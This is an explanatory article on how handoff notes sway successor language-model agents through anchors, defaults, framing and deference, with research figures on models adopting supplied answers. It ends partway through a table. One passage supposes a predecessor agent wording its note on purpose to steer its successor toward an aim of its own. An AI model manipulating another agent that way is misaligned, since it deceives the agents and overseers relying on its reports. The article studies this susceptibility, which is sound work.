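# How framing, anchors and defaults in their context sway language model agents

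## What a successor agent reads, and four ways the text can sway it

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a text and writes an action, such as a search, a shell command or a file edit. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and has the model read it again. Long tasks often take more than one run of this loop, so one agent starts the work and another finishes it. Much of what the first agent passes to the second is written text.

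The notes an agent leaves can push its successor's choices further than the facts in them warrant. Psychologists have studied the same effect in people since at least the 1950s, and four of their concepts carry over to agents fairly directly: anchors, defaults, framing effects and deference to a source. The effect isn't necessarily harmful, since a good note is meant to change what its reader does.

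### Contexts, episodes and handoff notes

A model's *context* is all the text it can read when it produces its next output: its instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened, and the results of its earlier actions. An *episode* is one bounded run of an agent, from its starting context to its end. Running a model does not normally change its parameters (the numbers learned in training), so anything not saved as text or files is lost when the episode ends. A new episode of the same model starts with no more information about the old one than a different model would have. We therefore call the agent that hands over work the *predecessor* and the agent that continues it the *successor*, even when both run on the same model.

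A *handoff note* is text that a predecessor writes so that a successor can continue the task. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, uses "handoff" for any point at which an agent compresses what it has learned into a short text and a successor works from that text instead of the experience. This includes the memory files that an agent keeps between episodes, the report that a sub-agent sends back, and compaction, in which an agent whose context is filling up replaces its history with a summary and continues. Compaction is easy to overlook because from outside it looks like one agent working without a break.

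How much the successor has besides the note depends on the set-up. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupt coding agents mid-task and compare several kinds of takeover. In repository-only takeover, the successor gets the code as the predecessor left it, with no history. In raw-trace takeover, it gets the full log of events. Takeover with notes falls between these two. In Liu's set-up, by contrast, an agent plays one "life" in a small simulated world with hidden rules, and the next agent receives only a note of at most 300 characters.

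Most coding successors are better off than that, since they can rerun the tests and reread the files. But code shows what a predecessor changed and seldom why, or which explanations it ruled out. The note may be the only record of that reasoning, and it also affects which checks the successor chooses to run.

### The payment test

Take a constructed case. An online shop has an automated test of its payment code, and the test fails in 4 of 20 runs. A coding agent investigates and finds one log in which two worker processes took the same payment from the queue. It concludes that the shop has a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order. It starts to rewrite the queue, changes two of the seven files involved, and reaches the end of its episode. It leaves this note:

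> Confirmed race condition. Continuing the queue rewrite, about three days left.

Only "Confirmed" is plainly wrong, because a single log can make a race condition plausible but can't confirm it. The rest fairly describes what the predecessor was doing and how long it estimated it would need.

Compare the sample note that KC and Budathoki print. Its first part is a mechanical checkpoint, with the changed files, the last test command and the result of that test, and it marks the work as unresolved. The predecessor's own remarks follow under separate labels, among them the evidence it observed, the remaining uncertainty and a recommended next action. The payment note has no place for uncertainty. (The structured note still ends in a recommendation, so it isn't free of influence either.)

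### Four kinds of pull

**"About three days" is an anchor**, a number or estimate already in the context that pulls a later estimate towards itself. The term comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

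People also anchor on their own partial calculations. When high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, the median estimate was 512 for those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 for those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman apply the same reasoning to planning. A project finishes on time only if every step goes well, but people start from the odds of a single step and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance of finishing on time. If agents plan in a similar way, the predecessor's three-day estimate may already be too low when the successor anchors on it.

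**"Continuing the queue rewrite" sets a default,** an option that takes effect, or is marked as chosen, unless the agent picks another. A successor that never considers whether to continue will keep rewriting the queue. The standard human example is organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. 42% ended up as donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. Switching took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the difference.

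Only a comparison with the group that had no default shows which default caused the 40-point gap. The donor default hardly moved anybody, and nearly all of the effect came from the other one. What people agree to on a form can also differ from what happens later. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of presumed-consent policies, treats such a policy as one of many factors in how many organs a country obtains. But *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) found that default options did shift the purchases of shopping agents on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

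**The words "continuing" and "left" also frame the choice as one between finishing a job and abandoning it.** The same choice could be described as one between rewriting five more files and spending an hour on a quicker test of the diagnosis. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts and options in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told people about a disease that would kill 600. Of 152 respondents, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. A second group of 155 read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain one, now worded as 400 people dying. Tversky and Kahneman argue that a rational preference should not reverse when only the wording changes, just as the relative height of two mountains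 should not reverse when the viewer moves. They add that a person's frame depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms, habits and character.

The word "confirmed" expresses confidence and so invites **deference**, which means adopting a claim because of who seems to have made it or how surely it is stated. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the effect of the source. They gave Yale students identical articles under different bylines. An article on the feasibility of an atomic submarine, for instance, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*. Opinions moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was distrusted. The students learned the facts about equally well in both conditions (84.0% and 81.5% correct on a quiz), so the byline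 mainly affected how they judged the facts. Over the following month, they tended to separate the content from its source, and their initial scepticism faded. A handoff note can cause the same separation immediately by passing on a claim without its source.

Stated confidence sways people in much the same way. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, one whose stated probabilities were about right and one who was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

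The four overlap. "Continuing" is both a default and a frame, and a default may work partly because people read it as a recommendation, which is close to deference. An experiment can separate them only by varying one while holding the others constant.

### Being moved by a note is not yet a mistake

If the predecessor had reproduced the collision twenty times, "confirmed" would be accurate, and a successor that ignored it would waste hours finding the same thing again. Liu reports that in the coding experiments in *Handoff Debt*, handoff material reduced the successor's work, though it had less effect on whether the successor solved the task. Tversky and Kahneman, in their 1974 article on errors in judgment, also call the mental shortcuts behind those errors "quite useful" in general. A note should influence its reader, but not more than its facts alone would.

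To measure that, one compares the successor with another that reads a neutral record of the same facts. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, build their tests on this logic. Each test has a control text and a treatment text that match except in one chosen respect. In the anchoring test, both texts ask a manager what share of a budget to allocate, and the treatment text first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. Any consistent gap between the answers must come from the added question. (With this method they found signs of all 30 biases they tested in at least some of 20 models available in 2024.)

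For the payment note, a neutral record might look like this:

| Words in the note | Role | Neutral counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| "Confirmed" | claim of confidence | One log shows two workers taking the same payment. |
| "Continuing the queue rewrite" | default | A queue rewrite exists in part. The next step is open. |
| "Continuing ... left" | frame | Two of seven files are changed, five are not. |
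| "about three days" | anchor | No figure, or the figure with its basis. |

The last row has no fully satisfactory neutral version. If the neutral record omits the estimate, its reader may lack useful information. If it includes the estimate, both readers see the anchor, so comparing them can't show the anchor's effect. An experimenter studying the anchor would do better to include an estimate in both texts and vary the number.

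Omission causes a similar difficulty. The payment note does not mention that the whole diagnosis rests on one log, and a successor may go wrong simply because it doesn't know this. A fair comparison gives both successors the same log and repository, so that only the wording of the note differs. One could also give the second successor the predecessor's entire history, as Liu does in one condition, but that answers a broader question, because a full history adds facts as well as removing slant. Liu's condition does help rule out the explanation that changing agents by itself hurts performance. With the full record, fresh agents on three 2026 models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra) did about as well as agents that had worked through the earlier rounds, or slightly better.

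### Lock-in as a difference between two rates

A successor may start on the inherited plan and drop it as soon as the evidence turns. That is influence, but it does limited damage. *Lock-in* is the more serious case: a successor keeps an inherited plan after evidence that would lead it to drop the plan had it read a neutral record of the same facts. Nobody can watch one run go both ways, so the measure compares rates over many runs. With $E$ for the contrary evidence,

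$$\text{lock-in} = P(\text{keep plan} \mid \text{slanted note}, E) - P(\text{keep plan} \mid \text{neutral record}, E).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 successors read the slanted payment note and another 100 read the neutral record. Each successor then finds that the payment test still fails in 4 of 20 runs when only one worker process is running. A collision between two workers can't cause those failures, so there is little reason left for the rewrite. If 60 of the successors with the slanted note continue the rewrite anyway, and 35 of those with the neutral record do, lock-in is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25.

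The 35 runs in which the neutral group kept the plan matter as much as the 60, because they show how often successors keep it without the slant. Some may judge the rewrite worth having for other reasons, and some may persist with whatever they are doing. If the neutral group had kept the plan in 58 runs, lock-in would be 0.02, which would suggest that this model tends to persist with any plan or misunderstood the evidence, and better notes would not help much. Lock-in can also be negative, for instance if the word "Confirmed" made successors suspicious enough to check. Taken at face value, 0.25 means that at least a quarter of successors kept the plan because of the slant, and the share is higher if the slant led some others to drop it.

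With 100 runs in each group, a rough 95% interval around the difference of 0.25 is 0.12 to 0.38. With 20 runs in each group and the same rates, it is −0.05 to 0.55, which is compatible with no lock-in. The difference also nearly vanishes when the evidence is strong enough to bring both rates close to zero or weak enough to leave both close to one. A finding of no lock-in therefore applies only to evidence about as strong as the experimenters used.

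None of this depends on why the predecessor wrote "Confirmed". It may have misread a log or run short of room. In Liu's worlds, chains of agents that were only trying to help the next player filled their notes with guesses about what had ended a life. A predecessor could also choose the word on purpose, because the rewrite serves some aim of its own. The successor reads the same eleven words in both cases, and its susceptibility determines how much they sway it. But the motive changes which measure of the effect matters. Honest errors aren't chosen for their effect, so the average effect of a slanted note is a reasonable guide to the damage. A predecessor that picks its words for their effect will look for the wording that works best, so the relevant figure is the largest effect that any plausible note can produce.

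## How a model weighs a supplied answer against its own

A successor that reads "Confirmed race condition" would usually already consider some causes more likely than others, based on the repository and the logs alone. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, treat a message as reshaping these existing preferences. Their rule describes the result with two numbers, one for how much of its own view the model keeps and one for how strongly the message influences it.

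### Prior weight and evidence tilt

Before it sees any message, a small model asked to compute 4 × 28 + 15 might assign a probability of 0.6 to the correct answer, 127, most of the rest to errors such as 137, and almost none to 4,000. When the line "my calculator showed 137" is added to its context, the model has a second distribution over answers, and the rule relates this distribution to the first.

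It works in log-odds. The odds between two answers are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Zero means a tie, and each further unit (a nat) multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Write $q$ for the probabilities before the message and $p$ for those after it. For the proposed answer $v$ and any other answer $y$,

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} \;=\; w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} \;+\; t.$$

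Here $w$ is the *prior weight*, which is how much of its initial preference between answers the model keeps, and $t$ is the *evidence tilt*, which is how far the message pushes the model toward the answer it proposes. With $w = 1$ the model keeps its full preference and adds the tilt, while with $w = 0$ the tilt alone determines the answer. A weight above 1 would mean that reading a message strengthened the model's initial preference.

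A low weight and a large tilt are easy to confuse because both tend to leave the model with the supplied answer. The tilt multiplies the odds of that answer by the same factor however plausible it was. A low weight reduces the penalty that an implausible answer would normally face. It also brings the odds between answers that the message never mentions closer to even. If the model favoured one of them over another by 8 to 1, the ratio becomes $8^w$ to 1, which is 2.3 to 1 at a weight of 0.4.

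### What Bayes' rule gives

Bayes' rule fixes both numbers once the reader knows how reliable the source is. Suppose there are $K$ possible answers, and the source is right with probability $r$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other $K-1$. If $v$ is the truth, the source names $v$ with probability $r$. If $y$ is the truth, it names $v$ only by mistake, with probability $(1-r)/(K-1)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

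$$\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = \frac{q(v)}{q(y)} \times \frac{r\,(K-1)}{1-r}.$$

In logarithmic form, a Bayesian reader's initial log-odds have a coefficient, or prior weight, of 1, and the tilt is $\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log(K-1)$. The tilt doesn't depend on the reader's own opinion, because the initial log-odds already include that opinion and letting it change the size of the update would count it twice. A source that guesses at random ($r = 1/K$) has a tilt of zero.

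Real sources make some errors more often than others, so how much credit a supplied answer deserves also depends on how often the source gives that answer wrongly. If an earlier agent blames a race condition for most intermittent failures, its note is weak evidence for a race condition, even if the agent is right fairly often overall.

### The payment test with numbers

Suppose the successor checks the logs itself and finds that one of the servers behind the payment test has an expired security certificate. Based on this evidence, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the certificate, 0.1 to the race condition and 0.1 to some third cause. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It then reads the note. The predecessor is right 69% of the time and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong causes, so the tilt is $\log(2 \times 0.69/0.31)$, or about 1.5.

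The race condition starts at odds of 0.1 to 0.8 against the certificate, a log-odds of −2.08. With a prior weight of 1, adding 1.5 gives −0.58, or odds of about 0.56 to 1, so the certificate is still more likely. With a prior weight of 0.4, the starting log-odds shrink to −0.83, adding 1.5 gives 0.67, and the race condition is more likely, at odds of about 1.95 to 1.

| Cause | Before the note | After it, prior weight 1 | After it, prior weight 0.4 |
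|---|---|---|---|
| Expired certificate | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Race condition | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Third cause | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Both readers gave the predecessor the same weight, but they reached opposite diagnoses because one gave less weight to its own findings. That lower weight also made the third cause more probable, although nothing in the note supports it.

In this example, the successor switches to the race condition if its prior weight is below 0.72. A Bayesian successor, which has a prior weight of 1, would switch only if its predecessor were right more than 80% of the time, while a successor with a weight of 0.4 would switch if its predecessor were right about 53% of the time. Even a note from a source that guesses at random would move the odds that the successor with a weight of 0.4 gives the race condition from 1 to 8 to about 1 to 2.3.

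### The measured weights

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, drawn from Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (2024), Qwen3 and Ministral 3 (2025), and Gemma 4 (2026). None is a frontier model of 2026. They ran more than ten million trials in eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear systems, logical constraints, physics, molecular sequences, quantum systems and genetics. In separate trials, the model solved each problem unaided, judged whether a supplied answer was correct, and solved the problem with the supplied answer in its context.

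The initial preference is the probability a model gives to an answer line before it sees any message. The prior weight is measured by putting different wrong values into the same message about the same problem. Suppose that, before the message, the log-odds of 137 against the correct answer are 2 nats higher than those of 157. If the gap is 0.8 nats when each value is the one supplied in the message, the weight is 0.8/2, or 0.4. The log-odds with the message were very close to a linear function of the initial log-odds, as the rule requires. The weight ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the nine models in the arithmetic suite, so every model gave its initial preference less than full weight.

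The weight also depended on whether the value came in a sentence from the user ("user" in the table) or as the result of a tool call ("tool").

| Model | Prior weight, user | Prior weight, tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
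| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

If these weights applied to the payment test, only Llama-3.3-70B would still rank the certificate first, and only when reading a user's sentence. Gemma-4-E4B kept none of its prior preference once a tool reported a value. The source matters for handoffs because the same note can be pasted into the instructions or read from a memory file by a tool call.

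When a supplied answer was attributed to a tool, models also favored it more, and all nine adopted wrong values more often. Which tool was named made little difference. The wording of the user's own message mattered more. In every model, "my calculator showed 137" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is 137", with a median gap of 17.6 percentage points in adoption. Nothing in the context proved that a calculator had been used, so anyone who can write the text can make an answer more persuasive by attributing it to a tool. The pattern has exceptions outside arithmetic (on one DNA task, Llama-3.3-70B trusted a tool less), and message-format experiments such as those with Claude Opus 5 can test whether newer models share it.

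The weights also vary by task, so no single number describes how much a model resists a supplied answer. Across 51 combinations of model and domain outside the arithmetic suite, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. For Llama-3.3-70B, the weight was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logical constraints.

### Tilts that hardly follow reliability

The tilt of 1.5 nats in the payment example is small compared with those in the arithmetic trials, which were between 7 and 36 nats. Part of the difference is reasonable, because naming the right number out of hundreds is harder than naming the right cause out of three. By the Bayesian formula, a source that is right 69% of the time justifies a tilt of about 7.6 nats when there are 900 possible answers and its errors are evenly spread. To justify a tilt of 36 nats under the same conditions, the source would have to be wrong less than once in a trillion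 uses.

These tilts also had to close a larger gap. Except for a model's own most likely mistakes, the wrong values shown started with average log-probabilities between −8.4 and −17.1. A value that starts 12 nats below the correct answer needs a tilt of 12 nats to become equally likely at a weight of 1, and 4.8 nats at a weight of 0.4.

A more direct test is to tell the model how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) did this with four-option questions on a Qwen and a Gemma model. By Bayes' rule, raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should raise the log-odds of the hinted answer by about 5.9. They rose by 1.46 for the Qwen model and 0.40 for the Gemma model. Both models moved towards the hint on average even when the declared accuracy was at or below chance, where Bayes' rule implies no movement or movement away. They did move away when the hint explicitly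 said that an option was *not* the answer, which lowered that option's log-odds by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. The models therefore responded much less to the source's declared accuracy than to which answer the hint named.

A prior weight below 1 might explain some of the movement at chance, since flattening a distribution raises the probability of any answer that started out unlikely. The weak response to declared accuracy needs another explanation, because changing the declared accuracy should change the tilt.

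### Familiar errors and near misses

Kawada and Kellis first sampled 48 unaided answers per problem from each model and identified its most common wrong answer. They then showed the model that number in some trials and, in others, wrong numbers that it had never produced, matched to be about as far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical error in 65.4% of trials and the matched numbers in 6.4%. The two 70-billion-parameter Llamas accepted their own errors 99% of the time and the matched numbers 63 to 66% of the time. Qwen3-4B's gap was only 6 percentage points, largely because it accepted nearly everything.

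It is rational for plausible answers to persuade more, and a Bayesian reader would give plausibility more weight than these models did. But wherever acceptance was not already near its ceiling, the log-odds of a model accepting its own typical error were also 0.64 to 1.48 higher than the error's measured probability explains. A reader that knew its source tends to make the same mistakes it does should favor those answers less.

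Handoffs between episodes of the same model come close to this worst case. The errors that one episode is most likely to write down are also those the next is most likely to find convincing, so agreement between them is poor evidence that an answer is correct. Kawada and Kellis extend the point to agents that share a model family or an upstream tool, though they ran no handoffs.

The same message can also help or harm depending on how well the model would do alone. On problems that a model could hardly ever solve, a wrong answer close to the truth raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. The same kind of message cut the rate from 76.3% to 22.4% on easier problems, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems that the model otherwise always got right. These figures compare harder and easier problems for each model, although the abstract describes the result in terms of weaker and stronger models.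 A wrong answer can help because some of the tilt towards it extends to neighbouring values. In the arithmetic trials, the correct answer gained up to 6.3 nats from messages that proposed a different number.

This gives a threshold for when a source is worth reading. Let $G$ be the model's accuracy alone, $P^+$ its accuracy after a correct message and $P^-$ its accuracy after a wrong one. With a source of reliability $r$, its overall accuracy is $rP^+ + (1-r)P^-$. If correct messages do more good than wrong ones, this exceeds $G$ when

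$$r > \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}.$$

With $G$ = 0.763 and $P^-$ = 0.224 from above, and an assumed $P^+$ of 0.95, the source must be right at least 74% of the time for consulting it to help. On the hardest problems in the analysed range, this threshold was below zero in eight of nine models, so even a source that was always slightly wrong helped. In five models, the threshold rose above 1 for some easier problems, so consulting such a source hurt however often it was right.

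Ignoring notes is still not a good policy. For a source that was right 80% of the time and otherwise narrowly wrong, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points compared with consulting it only when it helped, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

The headline figure of 93 to 100% comes from logical constraint problems, in which the model gets a list of clauses such as "x1 or x3 or not x6" and has to find true or false values that satisfy all of them. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check clause by clause. When the context contained an assignment that broke at least one clause, all twelve models returned it as their own answer in 93 to 100% of trials. In separate trials, the models judged a sample of 2,287 such assignments. Eleven models rejected 90 to 100% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected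 73%. Each model still adopted 93 to 100% of the assignments it had rejected, and the rate was 100% for Qwen3-32B, which had rejected all of them.

However, the two kinds of trial allowed very different amounts of working. When the models solved the problem, the experimenters switched off their thinking mode and told them to give only the answer line, with "no explanations, no working". When the models judged the assignments, they could write up to 4,096 tokens of working first. When limited to a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve did no better than chance once valid and invalid assignments counted equally, though most could still judge a single clause. The judging trials that allowed working also included only invalid assignments, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

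These trials show that being able to check an answer gives a model little protection if nothing makes it run the check. They don't support the abstract's stronger claim that models adopt answers "even after internally verifying their invalidity". The models did that verification outside these trials, under easier conditions, and most had probably not worked out that the assignment was invalid by the time they had to answer. The required format also left them no way to decline, and in the tool version of the task they were instructed to use the tool.

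In the physics and molecular biology tasks, the models had 4,096 tokens in which to reason, but ten of the twelve used a median of 33 or fewer. In the cells where checking was informative, those ten adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers that they had rejected in separate checks. Gemma-4-31B wrote out more working, and the more it wrote, the less it adopted. Its adoption rate was 45% in the third of trials with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest, compared with 93% when it had to answer at once. The other task where a rejection measurably lowered adoption was writing out the complementary strand of a DNA sequence, which a reader can check letter by letter.

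Agents in 2026 normally reason before they act and can run tests, so the 93 to 100% figure probably doesn't describe them. In practice, though, they may still fail to act on what they can check. A successor might recognize, if asked, that one log can't confirm a race condition, but keep rewriting the queue because nobody asked. Kawada and Kellis recommend making sure that the result of a check reliably affects the next action. For the payment test, that could mean running it with a single worker first and resuming the rewrite only if the failures disappear.

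### Tests inside the network

Kawada and Kellis intervened on the models' internal states to test whether a model fails to detect that an answer is wrong or detects it but doesn't use that information, which behaviour alone can't show. They did this mostly in the smaller models and on arithmetic.

They first traced where the supplied number takes effect. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, so they copied the internal state at one layer and position from one run into another and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the state at the position of the supplied number controlled the answer through the early layers. From about layer 25 of 32, the answer depended instead on the state at the position where the answer begins, and the shift came at a similar relative depth in Qwen3-8B. It also mattered to Llama's answers whether the number was presented as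 a proposed answer. When the text attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, acceptance fell from 85.7% to 33.1%. Internally, Qwen3-8B raised the unrelated number more than the proposed one, so this finding doesn't generalise even across two small models.

The test of whether a model checks a supplied answer uses last digits. Since 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, a reader can rule out 138 without doing the full sum, but not 137. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the supplied number had the right last digit, with 84% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 75% in Gemma-4-E4B. Pushing the state along the corresponding direction raised Gemma's acceptance of supplied answers from 37% to 53% but barely changed Llama's. So Llama's internal state held at least as clear a trace of the check as Gemma's, but with no detectable effect on its answer.

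A final experiment split Llama's internal state into a part that corresponds to words the model is disposed to produce and a remainder. Swapping the first part between a run that accepted the supplied number and one that didn't left acceptance at 46.7%, while swapping the remainder reduced it to zero. When the model gave a verdict on the number after answering, the verdict was consistent with the altered answer. If this holds more widely, a successor's explanation of why it kept a plan may be a poor guide to the actual cause.

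That condition is very uncertain. The experiment used only 60 arithmetic problems, although the result was similar in Qwen3-8B. The clean split also depends on how the state is divided, since both parts affected the answer under another standard method. The last-digit direction may also reflect other properties that correlate with the last digit.

### From answers to plans

Kawada and Kellis could measure the prior weight from the probabilities of short answers, and they call it a prediction where those probabilities are unavailable. A successor choosing what to do next doesn't give a single short answer. The same plan can be worded in thousands of ways, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of how much the model favours the plan.

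The prior weight could be estimated even where no answer is correct, because it compares preferences before and after a message and uses the correct answer only as a fixed reference point. An experimenter could give successors a list of next steps (continue the rewrite, renew the certificate, run the single-worker test), vary which one the note recommends, and fit the same slope over many cases. *BASIL* (2025) also works without an answer key. It asks a model for its prior probability of an uncertain outcome, the likelihood of the evidence and its updated probability, and calculates the rational update from the model's own figures. Both methods would describe how an agent acts only if the preferences it reports match the steps it takes.

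The limited evidence from less clear-cut questions also shows models discounting their priors. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that proposes and tests scientific hypotheses, combines a model's initial belief in a hypothesis with experimental results. When the model did the combining itself, with the evidence in its context, a strong prior belief dropped to 0.51. Combining the two by formula gave 0.74. The model's figure of 0.51 corresponds to a prior weight near zero, although this is one diagnostic example. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, included qualitative cases in their tests and found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

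Larger models may do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared open models from five families and found that expected and observed updates correlate more closely in larger and more capable ones. But a model whose updates were always twice the right size would still show a perfect correlation, so this result doesn't show that prior weights approach 1. The table of weights is more encouraging, since the largest models within a family mostly kept more of their own view than the smallest. Whether the trend continues up to frontier models is unknown.

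Plans differ from answers in two ways that measurements of prior weight don't capture. The rule describes how likely a model finds each cause, but the choice of a next step also depends on the time and effort each option takes. A successor that thinks a race condition 58% likely should still run a one-hour test before it spends three days on a rewrite. One that thinks it 30% likely might sensibly finish the rewrite if only an hour of work remained. A note can also propose a plan that the reader had never considered but immediately recognises as good. Under the rule, an answer with almost no initial probability is one the model finds implausible, but a plan may start with almost none because the model hadn't thought of it.

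Under this rule, the order of messages also matters. If each message acts on the distribution left by the previous one, a weight below 1 shrinks the effect of everything that came earlier. In the payment test with a weight of 0.4, a second message of equal strength that names the certificate leaves the odds on the race condition at about 0.29 to 1 if it arrives after the note, and about 1.76 to 1 if it arrives before. For a Bayesian reader, the odds return to 1 to 8 in either order.

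In the arithmetic trials with two messages, all nine models gave the later message more weight, though in seven of them the interaction between the messages was weaker than the rule predicts. This is evidence against lock-in, because early opinions would harden only at a prior weight above 1, and no model in the study had one. By this mechanism, a successor that reads a slanted note and then good contrary evidence should give the evidence too much weight. However, compaction summaries and the successor's own progress notes can restate the inherited diagnosis after the evidence has come in. The models largely discounted word-for-word repeats, but a differently worded message that agreed with the first still added to its effect.

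## Earlier estimates as anchors

According to the payment note, the queue rewrite has about three days left. Suppose the successor could instead buy a ready-made queue and connect it in four and a half days. It should finish the rewrite only if it expects that to be quicker, so a number that shifts its estimate by one day can change which option it chooses.

### The anchoring index

The standard test uses three groups that read the same material except for one number. In the payment case, one group of successors reads "about three days left", a second reads "about ten days left", and a third gets no estimate. Each successor then estimates the remaining work. Say the median answers are 4.2 days after the low anchor, 7.0 days after the high anchor and 5.0 days with no anchor (all invented numbers). The *anchoring index*, from a 1995 paper by the psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman,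 divides the gap between the anchored groups by the gap between the anchors:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}} = \frac{7.0 - 4.2}{10 - 3} = 0.4.$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means the higher anchor produced the lower estimates. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put the usual index for people at about 0.4 to 0.6.

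The formula doesn't use the group without an anchor, but comparing the other groups with it shows how far each anchor moved the median. Here the low anchor pulled the median down by 0.8 of a possible 2 days and the high anchor pulled it up by 2 of a possible 5, which is 40% each. Only the low anchor changes the decision, though. A successor would buy the queue at 5.0 days, the median without an anchor, or at 7.0 days, but would carry on with the rewrite at 4.2 days. A large index is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of plan, because the plan changes only if the shifted estimate crosses the point at which another option becomes better.

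### When an anchor deserves some weight

One could object that the successor *should* move towards the note's number. The predecessor spent a whole episode working in that code, so its estimate is evidence of how long the work will take.

How much weight it deserves depends on how accurate the two agents are. Suppose their estimates have independent errors that average out to zero, with a typical size of $s$ for the successor and $p$ for the predecessor. The mixture with the smallest expected squared error gives the predecessor's number a weight of

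$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + p^2}.$$

If the two estimates are equally accurate, the predecessor's should get a weight of 0.5. If the predecessor's errors are typically twice as large, the weight should be 0.2, and a number from a slot machine should get no weight at all. An anchoring index of 0.4 would therefore be slightly too low in the first case, twice what it should be in the second, and entirely error in the third.

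Someone asked "is it more or less than 65%?" might reasonably suspect that the questioner chose 65 because it is close to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to produce the number, so participants had no reason to suspect this. Experiments on language models have used both irrelevant anchors and anchors that could be informative. Only a shift toward an irrelevant number is enough by itself to show bias, because moving toward a number that could be informative can be reasonable.

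### Estimates with a plausible source

Early work on GPT models mostly used anchors that were informative about the answer. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) put 62 forecasting questions from an online prediction game to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 30 times each. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on the Sunday of a beer festival. Every version of the question gave the temperature at the same hour a week earlier, 68°F. One version added that a player called Tom predicted 60°F, and another that a player called Sally predicted 76°F. Other questions used facts as anchors, such as the lowest and highest price of Tesla's stock the previous Tuesday.

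The models' answers differed in the same direction as the hints in 151 of 162 comparisons. On the first question in the set, two hints 600 units apart moved GPT-4's answers apart by 123, GPT-4o's by 317 and GPT-3.5's by 399, giving indices of roughly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Lou and Sun call this bias, but some use of the hints may be reasonable, since last week's high is some evidence about next week's price and Sally may know something about Ottawa. The experiment shows that these models used the hints, but it can't show that they used them too much, because nobody worked out how much weight the hints deserved.

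Still, of the anchoring experiments, this one is the most like a handoff note, because in both the number comes from somebody who had a reason for it. All three models are now at least two years old.

### Numbers that carry no information

Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on eleven models from 2024 and 2025. In the first, the model said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500, and then estimated it. In the second, the model read an irrelevant sentence before the question. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about the weight of a pelican. The table gives the share of questions on which each of six models showed a clear effect.

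| Model | Comparison question | Slot-machine number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
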